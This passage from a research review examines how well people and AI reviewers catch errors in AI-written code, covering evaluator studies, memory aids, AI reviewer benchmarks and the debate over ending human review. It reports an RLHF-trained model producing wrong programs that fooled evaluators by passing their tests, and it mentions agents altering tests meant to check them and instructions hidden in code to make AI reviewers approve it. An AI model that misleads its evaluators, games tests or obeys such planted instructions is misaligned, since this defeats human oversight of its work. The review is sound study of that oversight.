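One explanation is that the students couldn't trace the code. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, with more branches and loops. A helper function lets readers check one piece and then treat it as a unit. Without helper functions, they have to relate more parts of the program to each other at once. In one example, the original model put its main decision in a short function called `check`, where students easily found the error. The trained model's wrong program for the same problem had nested loops and conditions and no helper functions.

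The other explanation is that the programs passed the students' tests. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test a student wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the student's tests. The program with the nested loops passed every test the students gave it, but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. If a student had picked three of the APPS tests at random, the program would have passed all three only about 2% of the time. Many inputs would therefore have made it fail, but the students didn't think of them.

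The tests probably explain more of the increase. The students' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with whether a program passed the two simplest tests, and at 0.49 with whether it was correct. Different people's verdicts correlated at 0.63, so the two tests predicted a student's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict did. Because the training rewarded passing those tests, the students would probably have accepted more wrong programs even if the code had been perfectly readable.

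Wen and colleagues think the two causes worked together, because students who couldn't follow the code had to rely on tests. That is plausible, but the training changed both the programs' readability and their test results. To separate the two, an experimenter could split a wrong program into helper functions without changing what it does, then check whether more people reject it. Some students may also not have known a correct method for solving the problem, and many probably ran out of time, since on average they used at least 90% of the ten minutes. The experiment rules out a drop in effort but doesn't separate reasoning depth from knowledge or time.

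The training itself also had problems. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) found that the training code Wen and colleagues used cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Helper functions take up space, so the limit may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the experiment with people, but they did retrain a model on the original paper's other task, answering questions about stories. With the full stories, a newer model and some smaller fixes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it hadn't improved in the original experiment.

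This makes the study weak evidence that ordinary training on human feedback produces misleading code, although its critics agree that the incentive to produce such code exists. The study is still evidence about the evaluators, who accepted nearly half of a set of wrong programs, regardless of why those programs looked right.

### Contractors and AI critics

The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues had more experience than the students (a median of five years of Python) and much more time (about 50 minutes per task). They could also run the code and consult reference manuals. Whoever planted a bug had to explain it in writing.

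The researchers compared the contractors with two AI critics, models that write code reviews. They used ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version trained for reviewing. Both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers had asked for bugs that a critic missed in at least one of three attempts, and if anything, this selection put the critics at a disadvantage.

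The person who planted each bug understood it well enough to explain it, so none was beyond all human understanding. Some reviewers may still have lacked the necessary knowledge, since some tasks involved particular Python libraries. The researchers ranked missing domain knowledge second among the causes of missed bugs, behind short reviews. But someone may write a short review after stopping early or after searching for an hour and finding nothing, so we can't tell from the ranking how many misses had to do with working memory.

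The bugs also weren't a good test of delocalized defects, because the code samples were usually short and the critics couldn't open other files in a project. McAleese and colleagues note that a real bug can be spread over many lines and be hard to locate or explain, and say they didn't investigate such bugs.

Some contractors reviewed code with a critic's help, starting from a form that already contained the critic's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. They often kept or deleted comments but less often added their own. Their reviews were more complete than those people wrote alone, though no more complete than the critic's, and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's. So the contractors mainly helped by removing false alarms. Checking a comment is easier than finding a bug, because the reader already knows from the comment where to look and often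 what is supposed to go wrong.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed answers that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a contractor who read the report agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a report, second contractors gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, since the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Even so, some of the first contractors had missed problems that other contractors recognised after reading a report.

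An automated review can also discourage developers from searching further. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which developers reviewed code with planted issues, some of them starting from an automated review. Those developers found almost none of the planted issues that the review had missed. Overall, they found no more planted issues than developers who worked without a review to start from.

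This casts doubt on estimates that add up what people and AI systems find separately. For example, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) estimates that people and the best AI reviewer together could catch 82.1% of the bugs in a collection from real projects. Human reviewers had found half of these bugs before the code was merged, and the other half were found later. The AI found 64.2% of the later half, or 32.1% of the total, and adding the 50% that people found gives 82.1%. The sum assumes that people who have read the AI's review will still find everything they would have found without it.

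### One wrong line

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing which kinds of error people miss. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a stated condition is false. 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, judged AI-written assertions about the results of short functions. Each of the 26 functions had one correct assertion and one that would reject some correct results.

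The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, which is no better than guessing. They were about equally confident in both cases. They took an average of 123 seconds when they caught a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. Taking more time may help, or careful programmers may both take longer and catch more errors.

The hardest wrong assertion was for a function called `common`, which returns the numbers that two lists share, in order and without repeats. Here `l1` and `l2` are the lists and `ret` is the function's result:

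```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

The last condition counts how often a number appears in the result, where every number appears once, so it doesn't remove repeats, although it looks as if it does. If `l1` is 1, 1, 2 and `l2` is 1, 4, the correct result is a single 1. The assertion takes 1 from `l1` twice, compares the result with 1, 1 and wrongly reports an error. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion realised it was wrong.

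Most programmers could probably work this out if they were given those two lists. But neither of the two examples in the description of `common` has a repeated number in the first list, so the assertion works on both, and someone who checked only the examples would have approved it. Finding the failing case may have been harder than following it, as with many of the concurrency bugs.

Other functions gave very different results. Kaufman and colleagues list five, including the three with the biggest gaps between the two assertions:

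| Function | Recognised the wrong assertion | Recognised the correct assertion |
|---|---|---|
| `common` | 10% | 92% |
| `has_close_elements` | 18% | 77% |
| `choose_num` | 60% | 61% |
| `any_int` | 75% | 82% |
| `match_parens` | 82% | 18% |

Only a dozen or so people judged each assertion, so the individual percentages are rough. But people didn't just approve everything, since most rejected a correct assertion about `match_parens` (last row).

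The researchers then asked ten more people to think aloud while judging assertions for these five functions. Assertions tended to be easier to judge when people could compare them with the documentation one condition at a time. For instance, the wrong assertion for `any_int` left out the requirement that the numbers be whole, which a reader could notice by going through the list of requirements. This kind of comparison doesn't expose the error in `common`, where the condition about repeats is present but does the wrong thing.

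People who decided that an assertion was wrong often worked through a failing example, but usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. A reader who works this way may never look for a counterexample if nothing looks suspicious. People were wrong in seven of the 12 cases where they relied partly on intuition.

The experiment makes some explanations other than reasoning difficulty less likely. Programming experience, skill in Python and practice at writing assertions didn't predict accuracy, so general knowledge probably wasn't the main problem. The researchers excluded answers given in less than 20 seconds and people who failed attention checks. A standard measure of how many branches an assertion contains didn't explain why the wrong ones were harder. However, nobody counted how many facts a reader had to combine to find each error, so the experiment can't show whether the difficulty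 came from combining facts or from thinking of the right example. Each assertion concerned a single function, so readers didn't have to search other files.

### How people read when AI is involved

Other experiments from 2026 measured how people read code but did not score the errors they found. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 32 practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each while a camera tracked their eyes. Some sections carried a label saying that an AI tool had generated them, but people had written all the code before such tools became common. Each section appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others, so any difference in reading was due to the label.

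People looked at labelled sections for longer. The label added about five seconds to an average of 15 on one six-line section, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a more complex section of 25 lines. But the label didn't change how far their eyes jumped between resting points. The researchers take short jumps as a sign of careful reading and long ones as a sign of skimming, so they conclude that people reviewed labelled code for longer but no more thoroughly.

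The length of the jumps is a doubtful measure of thoroughness for delocalized errors. A reader who traces a value from one function to another has to jump between distant lines, so by this measure her careful work would look like skimming. The extra time is also hard to interpret. Each label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used it in their review. Some of them repeatedly compared the prompt with the code. This takes time and can reveal code that does the wrong job, but it might not reveal a conflict with another function.

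Some participants expected AI-written code to pass the tests but still contain errors, especially where parts of a program meet. They couldn't check for such errors in this experiment because the researchers had removed the lines that depended on other files. The experiment separates the effect of the AI label from differences in people's knowledge and in the quality of the code. It measures attention, so it can't show whether the extra looking helped anyone understand what the code does.

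AI-written suggestions also give reviewers more to read. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which a company's review tool showed AI-written patches in response to reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer, apparently because reviewers felt responsible for checking the patches as well as the original code. The slowdown disappeared when the tool collapsed the patches for reviewers and expanded them only for the code's author. The trial measured time, and it is unclear from the published account of the slowdown whether reviewers caught more errors.

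In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the mental effort of reading code with an AI assistant. Twenty computer science students read six pieces of Java code, each about 30 to 70 lines long, and answered four questions about each. They could use Google's Gemini while reading three of the pieces, but not while answering the questions. Every few seconds, a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder buzzed, and the student pressed a button. People respond more slowly when the main task takes more mental effort.

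With the assistant available, students responded 11.2% more slowly on average. The researchers excluded periods when students were typing, because typing could have delayed the button press. Students' own ratings of workload and difficulty didn't change significantly, so they apparently didn't notice the extra load. White and colleagues think this load came from reading the code while checking the assistant's explanation against it.

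The effect was 12.7% during reading and 6.9% during the questions, when students no longer had the assistant. White and colleagues suggest that students who had relied on it understood the code less well and had to work harder to answer. About a quarter of them said they had read its explanations instead of the code. But average scores were almost identical, at 3.22 out of 4 with the assistant and 3.23 without it, so they give no direct sign of poorer understanding. The questions were too easy to show whether understanding differed, since students answered all four correctly on about half of the tasks. Tiredness from the busier reading period could also explain the slower responses.

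This is the most direct measurement of load in these experiments, and comparing each student with herself removes most differences in knowledge. But it measures the load added by dividing attention between code and an assistant, which is separate from how many facts the code requires a reader to combine. The researchers wrote the code themselves and didn't ask anyone to find bugs, so the results can't show whether the added load causes people to miss errors.

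*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) found signs that students put in less mental effort when they wrote code with AI. The study recorded 60 computer science students in Italy and Denmark during two 20-minute Java tasks, one with ChatGPT and one without. In the first task, students using ChatGPT had a lower ratio of two kinds of brain wave, a ratio that usually rises with mental effort. In the second, those using ChatGPT blinked more, and people tend to blink less when concentrating on reading.

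The evidence is modest, because each of these signs appeared in only one of the two tasks, and heart rate and sweating didn't differ clearly. It also doesn't contradict the result from the reading experiment. An assistant can save a programmer the effort of writing a solution, but it gives anyone who still has to read the code a second text to read. Burelli and colleagues measured engagement during programming and performance on the whole task, but not which errors people could see, so their study doesn't separate reasoning depth from knowledge, time or attention.

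People who put less effort into writing a program may know less about it afterwards. Burelli and colleagues cite an experiment by Sankaranarayanan (2026) in which people with unrestricted AI help built software as productively as people whose use of AI was more structured. When both groups later had to maintain the software without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39% of the structured group. A program's author normally has chunks and facts about it that a reviewer lacks. When an AI model writes most of the code, the person who submits it may know little more about it than the reviewer does. Both could then miss an error because they don't know the program well enough, even if they are excellent programmers.

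### What nobody has measured

As of late 2026, no experiment appears to have scored how well people find errors in AI-written changes that span several files, or compared their results on errors that require different depths of reasoning. McAleese and colleagues scored how well people found errors, but in short pieces of code. Kaufman and colleagues compared different wrong assertions, but each was about one function. Claims that people can't follow AI-written code across components therefore rest on older experiments with human-written code and on theories of memory.

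In practice, many errors in AI-written code get through before the limits of working memory matter. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub collection received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviews that took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects by AI developers and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code. The decline appeared in changes with and without detectable AI use, so it may have more to do with the growing volume of code than with trust in AI. An experiment that pays people to read every line will miss these causes. Studying review records avoids that problem but can't show what people would have found if they had looked.

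Researchers could run the missing experiment without planting bugs, by using the AI-written patches that failed Yu and colleagues' stricter tests. Some of the errors are in one line, like the missing `str()`, and others may resemble the Django patch that changed `escape` but not `urlize`. Researchers could sort the errors by how many facts a reader has to combine, then give everyone the same amount of time but different amounts of help. For the Django patch, one group would get only the project and the patch, a second would also see `urlize` beside the patch, and a third would get all of that plus a web address that exposes the error. If seeing `urlize` is enough for people to notice the error, the difficulty was in locating the relevant code. If they also need the address, they had trouble thinking of the case. If they have everything and can answer a question about each fact separately,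 but still can't work out what the page will display, the difficulty is probably in relating the facts.

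## Experiments that take the memory load off the reader

Researchers can also study why readers miss errors by giving them help and seeing whether they miss fewer. Suppose Dev, who forgot the order of the arguments to `shipping`, catches the mistake after getting a blank sheet of paper to write on. The paper contains no facts about Python or the shop, so he must already have known them. He lacked the capacity to hold them, the attention to compare them or a good way to search for them.

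Unlike a blank sheet of paper, most real aids do more than relieve memory. A checklist also shows a reader what kinds of error to expect, and an AI reviewer's comment shows her where to look. An aid can also fail for reasons unrelated to memory, such as the effort of using it. So if an aid makes no difference in a trial, that is weak evidence that memory wasn't the problem.

### Writing the state down

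In *Using Tracing and Sketching to Solve Programming Problems*, Cunningham, Blanchard and colleagues collected the scratch paper of students in an introductory Python course. For one question, students had to find the final values of two variables, `a` and `b`, which started at 10 and 3 and changed on each of three passes through a loop. On each pass, `a` became the old `b` plus the pass number, and `b` became the old `a` minus the pass number.

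Unlike the variables in Crichton's experiments, these change on every pass, so a reader has to discard old values as well as remember new ones. A full written trace would list 10, 4, 11, 5 beside `a` and 3, 9, 2, 8 beside `b`. Sixty-five students answered the code-reading questions correctly 82% of the time when they wrote a trace like this and 61% of the time when they wrote nothing. An international study in 2004 found 75% and 50%. Students who wrote only part of a trace did about as badly as those who wrote nothing.

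These students chose whether to trace on paper, so the gap may partly reflect differences in knowledge. A student who doesn't understand loops can't trace one on paper either, and an unfinished trace may just show where a student got stuck.

Xie, Nelson and Ko (2018), in *An Explicit Strategy to Scaffold Novice Program Tracing*, dealt with this problem by randomly assigning 24 beginners to two groups. Thirteen spent five to ten minutes learning to go through a program line by line, draw a small table for each function call, and cross out a value whenever it changed. The other 11 used whatever method they liked. Everyone then predicted the output of six short Java programs.

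The group with the tables scored 30.0 out of 36 on average, and the others 24.6. The difference was clearest on a program with several variables and nested conditions, where a memory aid should help most. On that program, 11 of the 13 got full marks. But the evidence is thin. The result just passes a one-sided test (p = 0.049), which considers only a difference in the expected direction, and an ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.1. The lesson also covered more than note-taking. Students learned to work out the rule for each part of a line instead of guessing, and the experimenters helped them apply the method to the first program.

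Both experiments gave people the input, so neither tested whether people would think of it themselves. A table would help a reviewer work out what happens when two customers redeem a coupon at the same time, but she would first have to think of that case.

### Guided reading and smaller changes

A checklist might help with that by prompting a reader to think of cases. In one trial, 67 Java developers at an Indian outsourcing company reviewed the jEdit changes from Baum's experiment. Some worked without help, some had an 18-item checklist, and others had a guided version that took them through the same items one class or method at a time and highlighted the code to check. The guided version should have required the least memory.

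Neither the plain checklist nor the guided one helped consistently. The plain checklist was associated with faster defect detection and less reported mental load on change B, the hardest of the three. The guided one was associated with better results on the small change and, in one analysis, worse results on change A. On average, the developers found only 12.5% of the defects in the small change, 7.5% in change A and 2.4% in change B, far below what Baum's reviewers managed. Most of them didn't regularly review code. On change A they answered an average of only 1.45 of four comprehension questions correctly, and freeing up memory can't do much for readers who haven't understood the code. On the small change, developers who reported more mental load found more defects, presumably because they were trying harder.

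The trial couldn't have isolated the effect of memory load anyway, because every defect had at least one related item on the checklist. The checklist may have helped readers find defects by hinting at them rather than by freeing working memory.

Guidance can also fail by having readers write notes that leave out what they will need later. Dunsmore's students who wrote a summary of each method in a prescribed order were much worse at finding swapped arguments than those who read freely. A summary such as "works out the cost of shipping" omits the order of the arguments, so the reader still has to remember it. In later trials of step-by-step reading techniques, two teams reported in 2004 that the techniques worked better than checklists, while others found no clear benefit.

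Splitting a large change into smaller ones gives the reviewer no extra information, so it is a cleaner test of the effect of memory load. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, Di Biase and colleagues (2018) asked 28 developers and students to review about 100 changed lines in a Java version of an arcade game. Some of the lines added a new behaviour for one enemy, and the rest reorganised code that all the enemies shared. Half of the participants received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received them in separate pull requests.

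The two groups found about the same number of the three planted defects, with 20 detections in the combined version and 17 in the split one. One defect was so hard that only one person in 28 found it. Both groups took about 14 minutes. But people who read the combined version raised six false alarms, compared with one in the other group. In one of the six, a reviewer objected that only a single class used a certain method, when other classes used it too. The split version's readers may have confused the two jobs less, which could explain the difference, though seven false alarms are very little evidence.

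Splitting a change across pull requests could hide some errors. If one pull request makes `checkout` drop sold-out items and another makes it charge `cart.total`, each looks fine by itself, and the reviewer of either one has less reason to consider that the total still includes the dropped items.

### Tools that follow values or search for failures

A slicer is a tool that works out which lines can affect a chosen value. Flowistry, a research slicer for Rust, fades out the other lines so that the reader can ignore them. The line that drops sold-out items has no effect on the stale total, so tracing the total backwards by hand never leads to it, and a similar tool for Python would fade it out. A reader who wonders why dropping an item doesn't change the price has found the error, but one who trusts the tool to show everything relevant will never look at that line.

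Some editors display parameter names inside each call. With the swapped arguments, the reader would see `total` beside `cart.weight()` and `weight` beside `price`, without having to remember or look up the parameter order. Showing reviewers the code with and without these labels would be a simple test of whether they miss this error because they can't keep the two orders in mind.

Debuggers also track the program's state so the reader doesn't have to remember it, but only for one execution at a time, and the reader has to choose which one. In LaToza and Myers' study, participants had a debugger, but half of their changes to jEdit still contained a bug.

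Model checkers and test generators search for failing cases automatically, but their results still have to be judged. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) rechecked the labels that Yu's stricter tests had given to 90 Django patches written by AI agents. They judged eight of the 60 "wrong" patches to be correct. In seven of these cases, the failing test required a detail that the problem report never mentioned, such as the name of a helper function. They also found that three of the 30 "correct" patches failed on inputs that no test had covered.

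For a machine-checked proof, somebody writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, and a proof checker confirms that the program meets it for every input, under stated assumptions. For the checkout, the specification might require the charge for goods to equal the sum of the prices of the items sent, less any coupon. Nobody could prove that the code with the stale total meets this requirement, and a reader could check the requirement without searching for every line that touches `total`.

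The reader's work then moves to the specification, where the same oversights can occur. For example, a specification might include the rule "if the coupon is unused, `redeem` returns its value and marks it as used". Each call to `redeem` satisfies this rule when it runs alone, so a proof that considers one call at a time would succeed, but two customers could still use the same coupon if their requests overlapped. A better rule is "no coupon is ever redeemed twice", with a proof that allows for simultaneous requests. The person writing the specification doesn't have to trace any steps, but does have to realise that simultaneous requests matter.

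### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer can search the project, trace the code and run tests, which takes nearly all of the memory load off a person. Whether it finds the errors depends partly on having the facts needed to recognize them. Zietsman (2026) planted five textbook boundary errors in short Python functions, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule for centuries. Anthropic's Claude found all five in each of five attempts.

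He then planted five errors that each broke a professional convention. Claude always found three of them and found a fourth in four attempts out of five. It never found the fifth, in a function that estimated interest rates between two known points by a method that bond traders don't use. The code was tidy and the arithmetic was correct, so only someone who knew the convention could spot the error.

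In another test, four AI reviewers looked at five more functions of this kind. In all 20 attempts, they missed a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis. Claude also approved a function that swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, each time stating the swapped figures as the official rule. Google's Gemini caught that error every time.

These errors need almost no tracing, and the models missed them for lack of knowledge. Zietsman also wrote specifications as examples with expected results, and running them exposed every planted error. He acknowledges that this comparison is unfair, because whoever wrote the examples already knew where the errors were. His samples are also tiny. But his main point holds without these results. A reviewer with only the code can check whether it is consistent, but has to guess what its owner wanted.

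Shen and colleagues tested AI reviewers on more realistic material. All 90 Django patches had passed the project's original tests, but 55 counted as wrong after the relabelling. Three Claude models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models had the problem report and the whole project, and could run their own tests, but had no access to the internet or the official fix.

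| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

More effort gives a model no facts about the project that it couldn't already look up, so the extra rejections came from using its information better. The models rejected only 6% to 20% of correct patches, depending on the model and setting.

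The high acceptance rates are hard to interpret. Another AI model judged that the problem report clearly required the tested behaviour for only six of the 55 wrong patches, and clearly didn't for 32. Opus at high effort accepted one of the six. In 111 of the 290 acceptances of wrong patches, the reviewer described the defect that made the patch wrong but apparently decided, perhaps rightly, that it didn't matter. AI models did this sorting and no person checked it, so the counts are approximate.

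Remembering the official fix didn't help either. Opus could often reproduce the fix, but it accepted wrong patches 71% of the time when it seemed to be relying on memory, compared with 46% otherwise. It may have approved patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, but those patches may also have been harder to judge.

AI reviewers scored lowest on changes to instruction files, which are written in ordinary prose rather than code and tell AI agents how to work on a project. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about such changes, then had three AI products review the same changes with access to the whole project. Each product raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the human reviewers' concerns, and together they raised 6.9%. About a third of the human reviewers' concerns were that something was missing,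 and others were that a rule was pointless or shouldn't exist.

Judging these files requires knowing what a team wants, but rarely requires tracing. The scoring was also strict, and even a second person would have missed some of the first person's concerns. Yang and colleagues cite much better results for ordinary code, with single tools reaching 20% to 32% on one benchmark and the best tool exceeding 70% on another.

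In practice, human and AI reviewers seem to divide the job in a similar way. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), more than 95% of AI agents' comments were about code defects or improvements, while people also commented on testing, asked questions to understand the change and passed on knowledge. Code grew more in length and complexity when developers adopted an agent's suggestion than when they adopted a person's, so the next reader may have more to keep in mind.

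*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at a Swedish company of two AI tools that gathered related code and documents for the reviewer. Developers generally preferred the tool that wrote a review up front to the one that waited for questions, though less so when they knew the code well. The trial recorded preferences, so it doesn't show which tool helped developers find more errors.

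### Which verdicts a person can check

A bug report is easy to check when it includes a failing case. For example, an AI reviewer might report that two customers can use the same single-use coupon if both requests load it before either saves. A developer can add a pause before the save, send two requests and look at the charges. She doesn't have to keep five changing values in mind or think of the scenario herself. In Shen's experiment, 216 of the 232 rejections came with a reproduction, either a specific input and its output or a command and its result.

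The reader still has to decide whether the result is wrong. The AI reviewers rejected a correct patch 27 times, and the later analysis found only one case where the claimed defect didn't occur. In 18 of the 27, the defect was real, but the official fix had it too. Rerunning the failing case would confirm those reports, but it wouldn't show whether the defects matter.

Reports without a failing case take more work to check. From a warning that `cart.total` may be out of date, the reader knows which lines to compare, but she still has to confirm that nothing else updates the total. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* gave some developers a review that listed every planted issue and told them that an AI had written it. They took as long as developers who started without a review, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Most of the planted issues were problems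 such as duplicated code and poor documentation, which have no failing case to run.

An "all clear" is a claim about every input and every order of events, so no single run can confirm it, and a reader who wants to be sure has to repeat the search. The verdict doesn't show how much searching the reviewer did. At low effort, Opus approved 18 patches without recorded reasoning, and six of those approvals were wrong. The notes attached to an approval are still worth reading because they often described the defect, but in 106 of the 290 mistaken approvals, the reviewer raised no concern.

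A reader can check a narrower claim of correctness without tracing the code. If a model checker has tried every order of two redemptions, or a proof checker has accepted a proof, the reader can examine just the specification and the assumptions. A team can also estimate how often an AI reviewer misses certain kinds of errors by inserting known examples into the code and counting how many it accepts. The estimate can't show whether a particular approval is right.

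### The argument for ending human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents should take over routine code review entirely. He objects to having people check AI-written code for two reasons. AI models can produce hundreds of lines of plausible code with subtle errors that show up only when someone runs the full tests or follows the data exhaustively, which a person reading a list of changes is badly placed to do. Agents also write code faster than people can read it, so reviewers fall behind and approve whatever looks right. He concludes that the assurance from human review is "illusory", and that people should step in only when an agent is unsure or a change is especially risky.

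Many developers would share his view of the problem. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents' code. More than half found large or multi-file changes hard to review, and about half had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code. According to Newman and colleagues, the software company StrongDM already tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The security organisation OWASP and the Debian operating system project instead require a person to review every change.

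The experiments with planted defects support a weaker claim than Monperrus's. Suppose one change in five is wrong, and a reviewer catches 40% of the wrong ones and rejects none of the others. Wrong changes then make up 13% of those she approves, down from 20% before review. Her approval is poor evidence that any one change is correct, but the review was still of some use. Monperrus presents no new experiment, and his belief that reviewers rarely catch deep errors rests partly on a 2015 paper from Microsoft.

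AI reviewers face the same objection. If a sixth of incoming patches are wrong, Shen and colleagues estimate that screening by Opus at high effort would raise the share of correct patches from 83% to 91%. Nobody seems to have asked people to judge those patches under the same conditions, so we can't tell from these figures whether agents or people are better at it. Monperrus suggests requiring several different agents to agree before a change goes through. That would have caught four of the five errors in Zietsman's last test, but not the medical coding error, because none of the four models had learned the rule.

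Monperrus also keeps people in charge of changes "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given". This exception may cover far more changes than he intends, since few shops write down that a sold-out item must not appear on the bill. Zietsman recommends roughly that teams write such rules down, but somebody has to notice that they're missing. An attacker can also hide instructions in the code to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it, a weakness that Monperrus admits has no complete solution.

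*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) recommends adding other controls on AI-written code but doesn't call reading it obsolete. Programmers stopped inspecting compiler output long ago, which is a precedent for moving the checks elsewhere when reading everything becomes impractical. But a compiler translates precise instructions, whereas an agent has to guess at vague ones and may alter the tests meant to check its work.

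Another reply is that people need to read code for reasons besides finding bugs. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used AI models to help analyse a sample of software developers' blog posts and online discussions. Many of the writers argued that careful review is how a team comes to understand its code and feel responsible for it, and how junior developers learn. If people stop reading code, they become worse at judging the next change, including the risky ones that Monperrus wants to leave to them. He thinks agents could explain changes on demand, and that teams could replace the lost conversations with pair programming and mentoring. Agarwal and colleagues present the argument as a theory to test, because their sources contain opinions rather than measurements.

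It also matters for memory, because people who stop reading the code no longer build the chunks that would help them judge an agent's warning about that code.

In the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues tracked, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. Duma and colleagues found much less review in their GitHub collection, so the rate depends on which projects are studied. It also depends on who counts as a reviewer, because for 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it.
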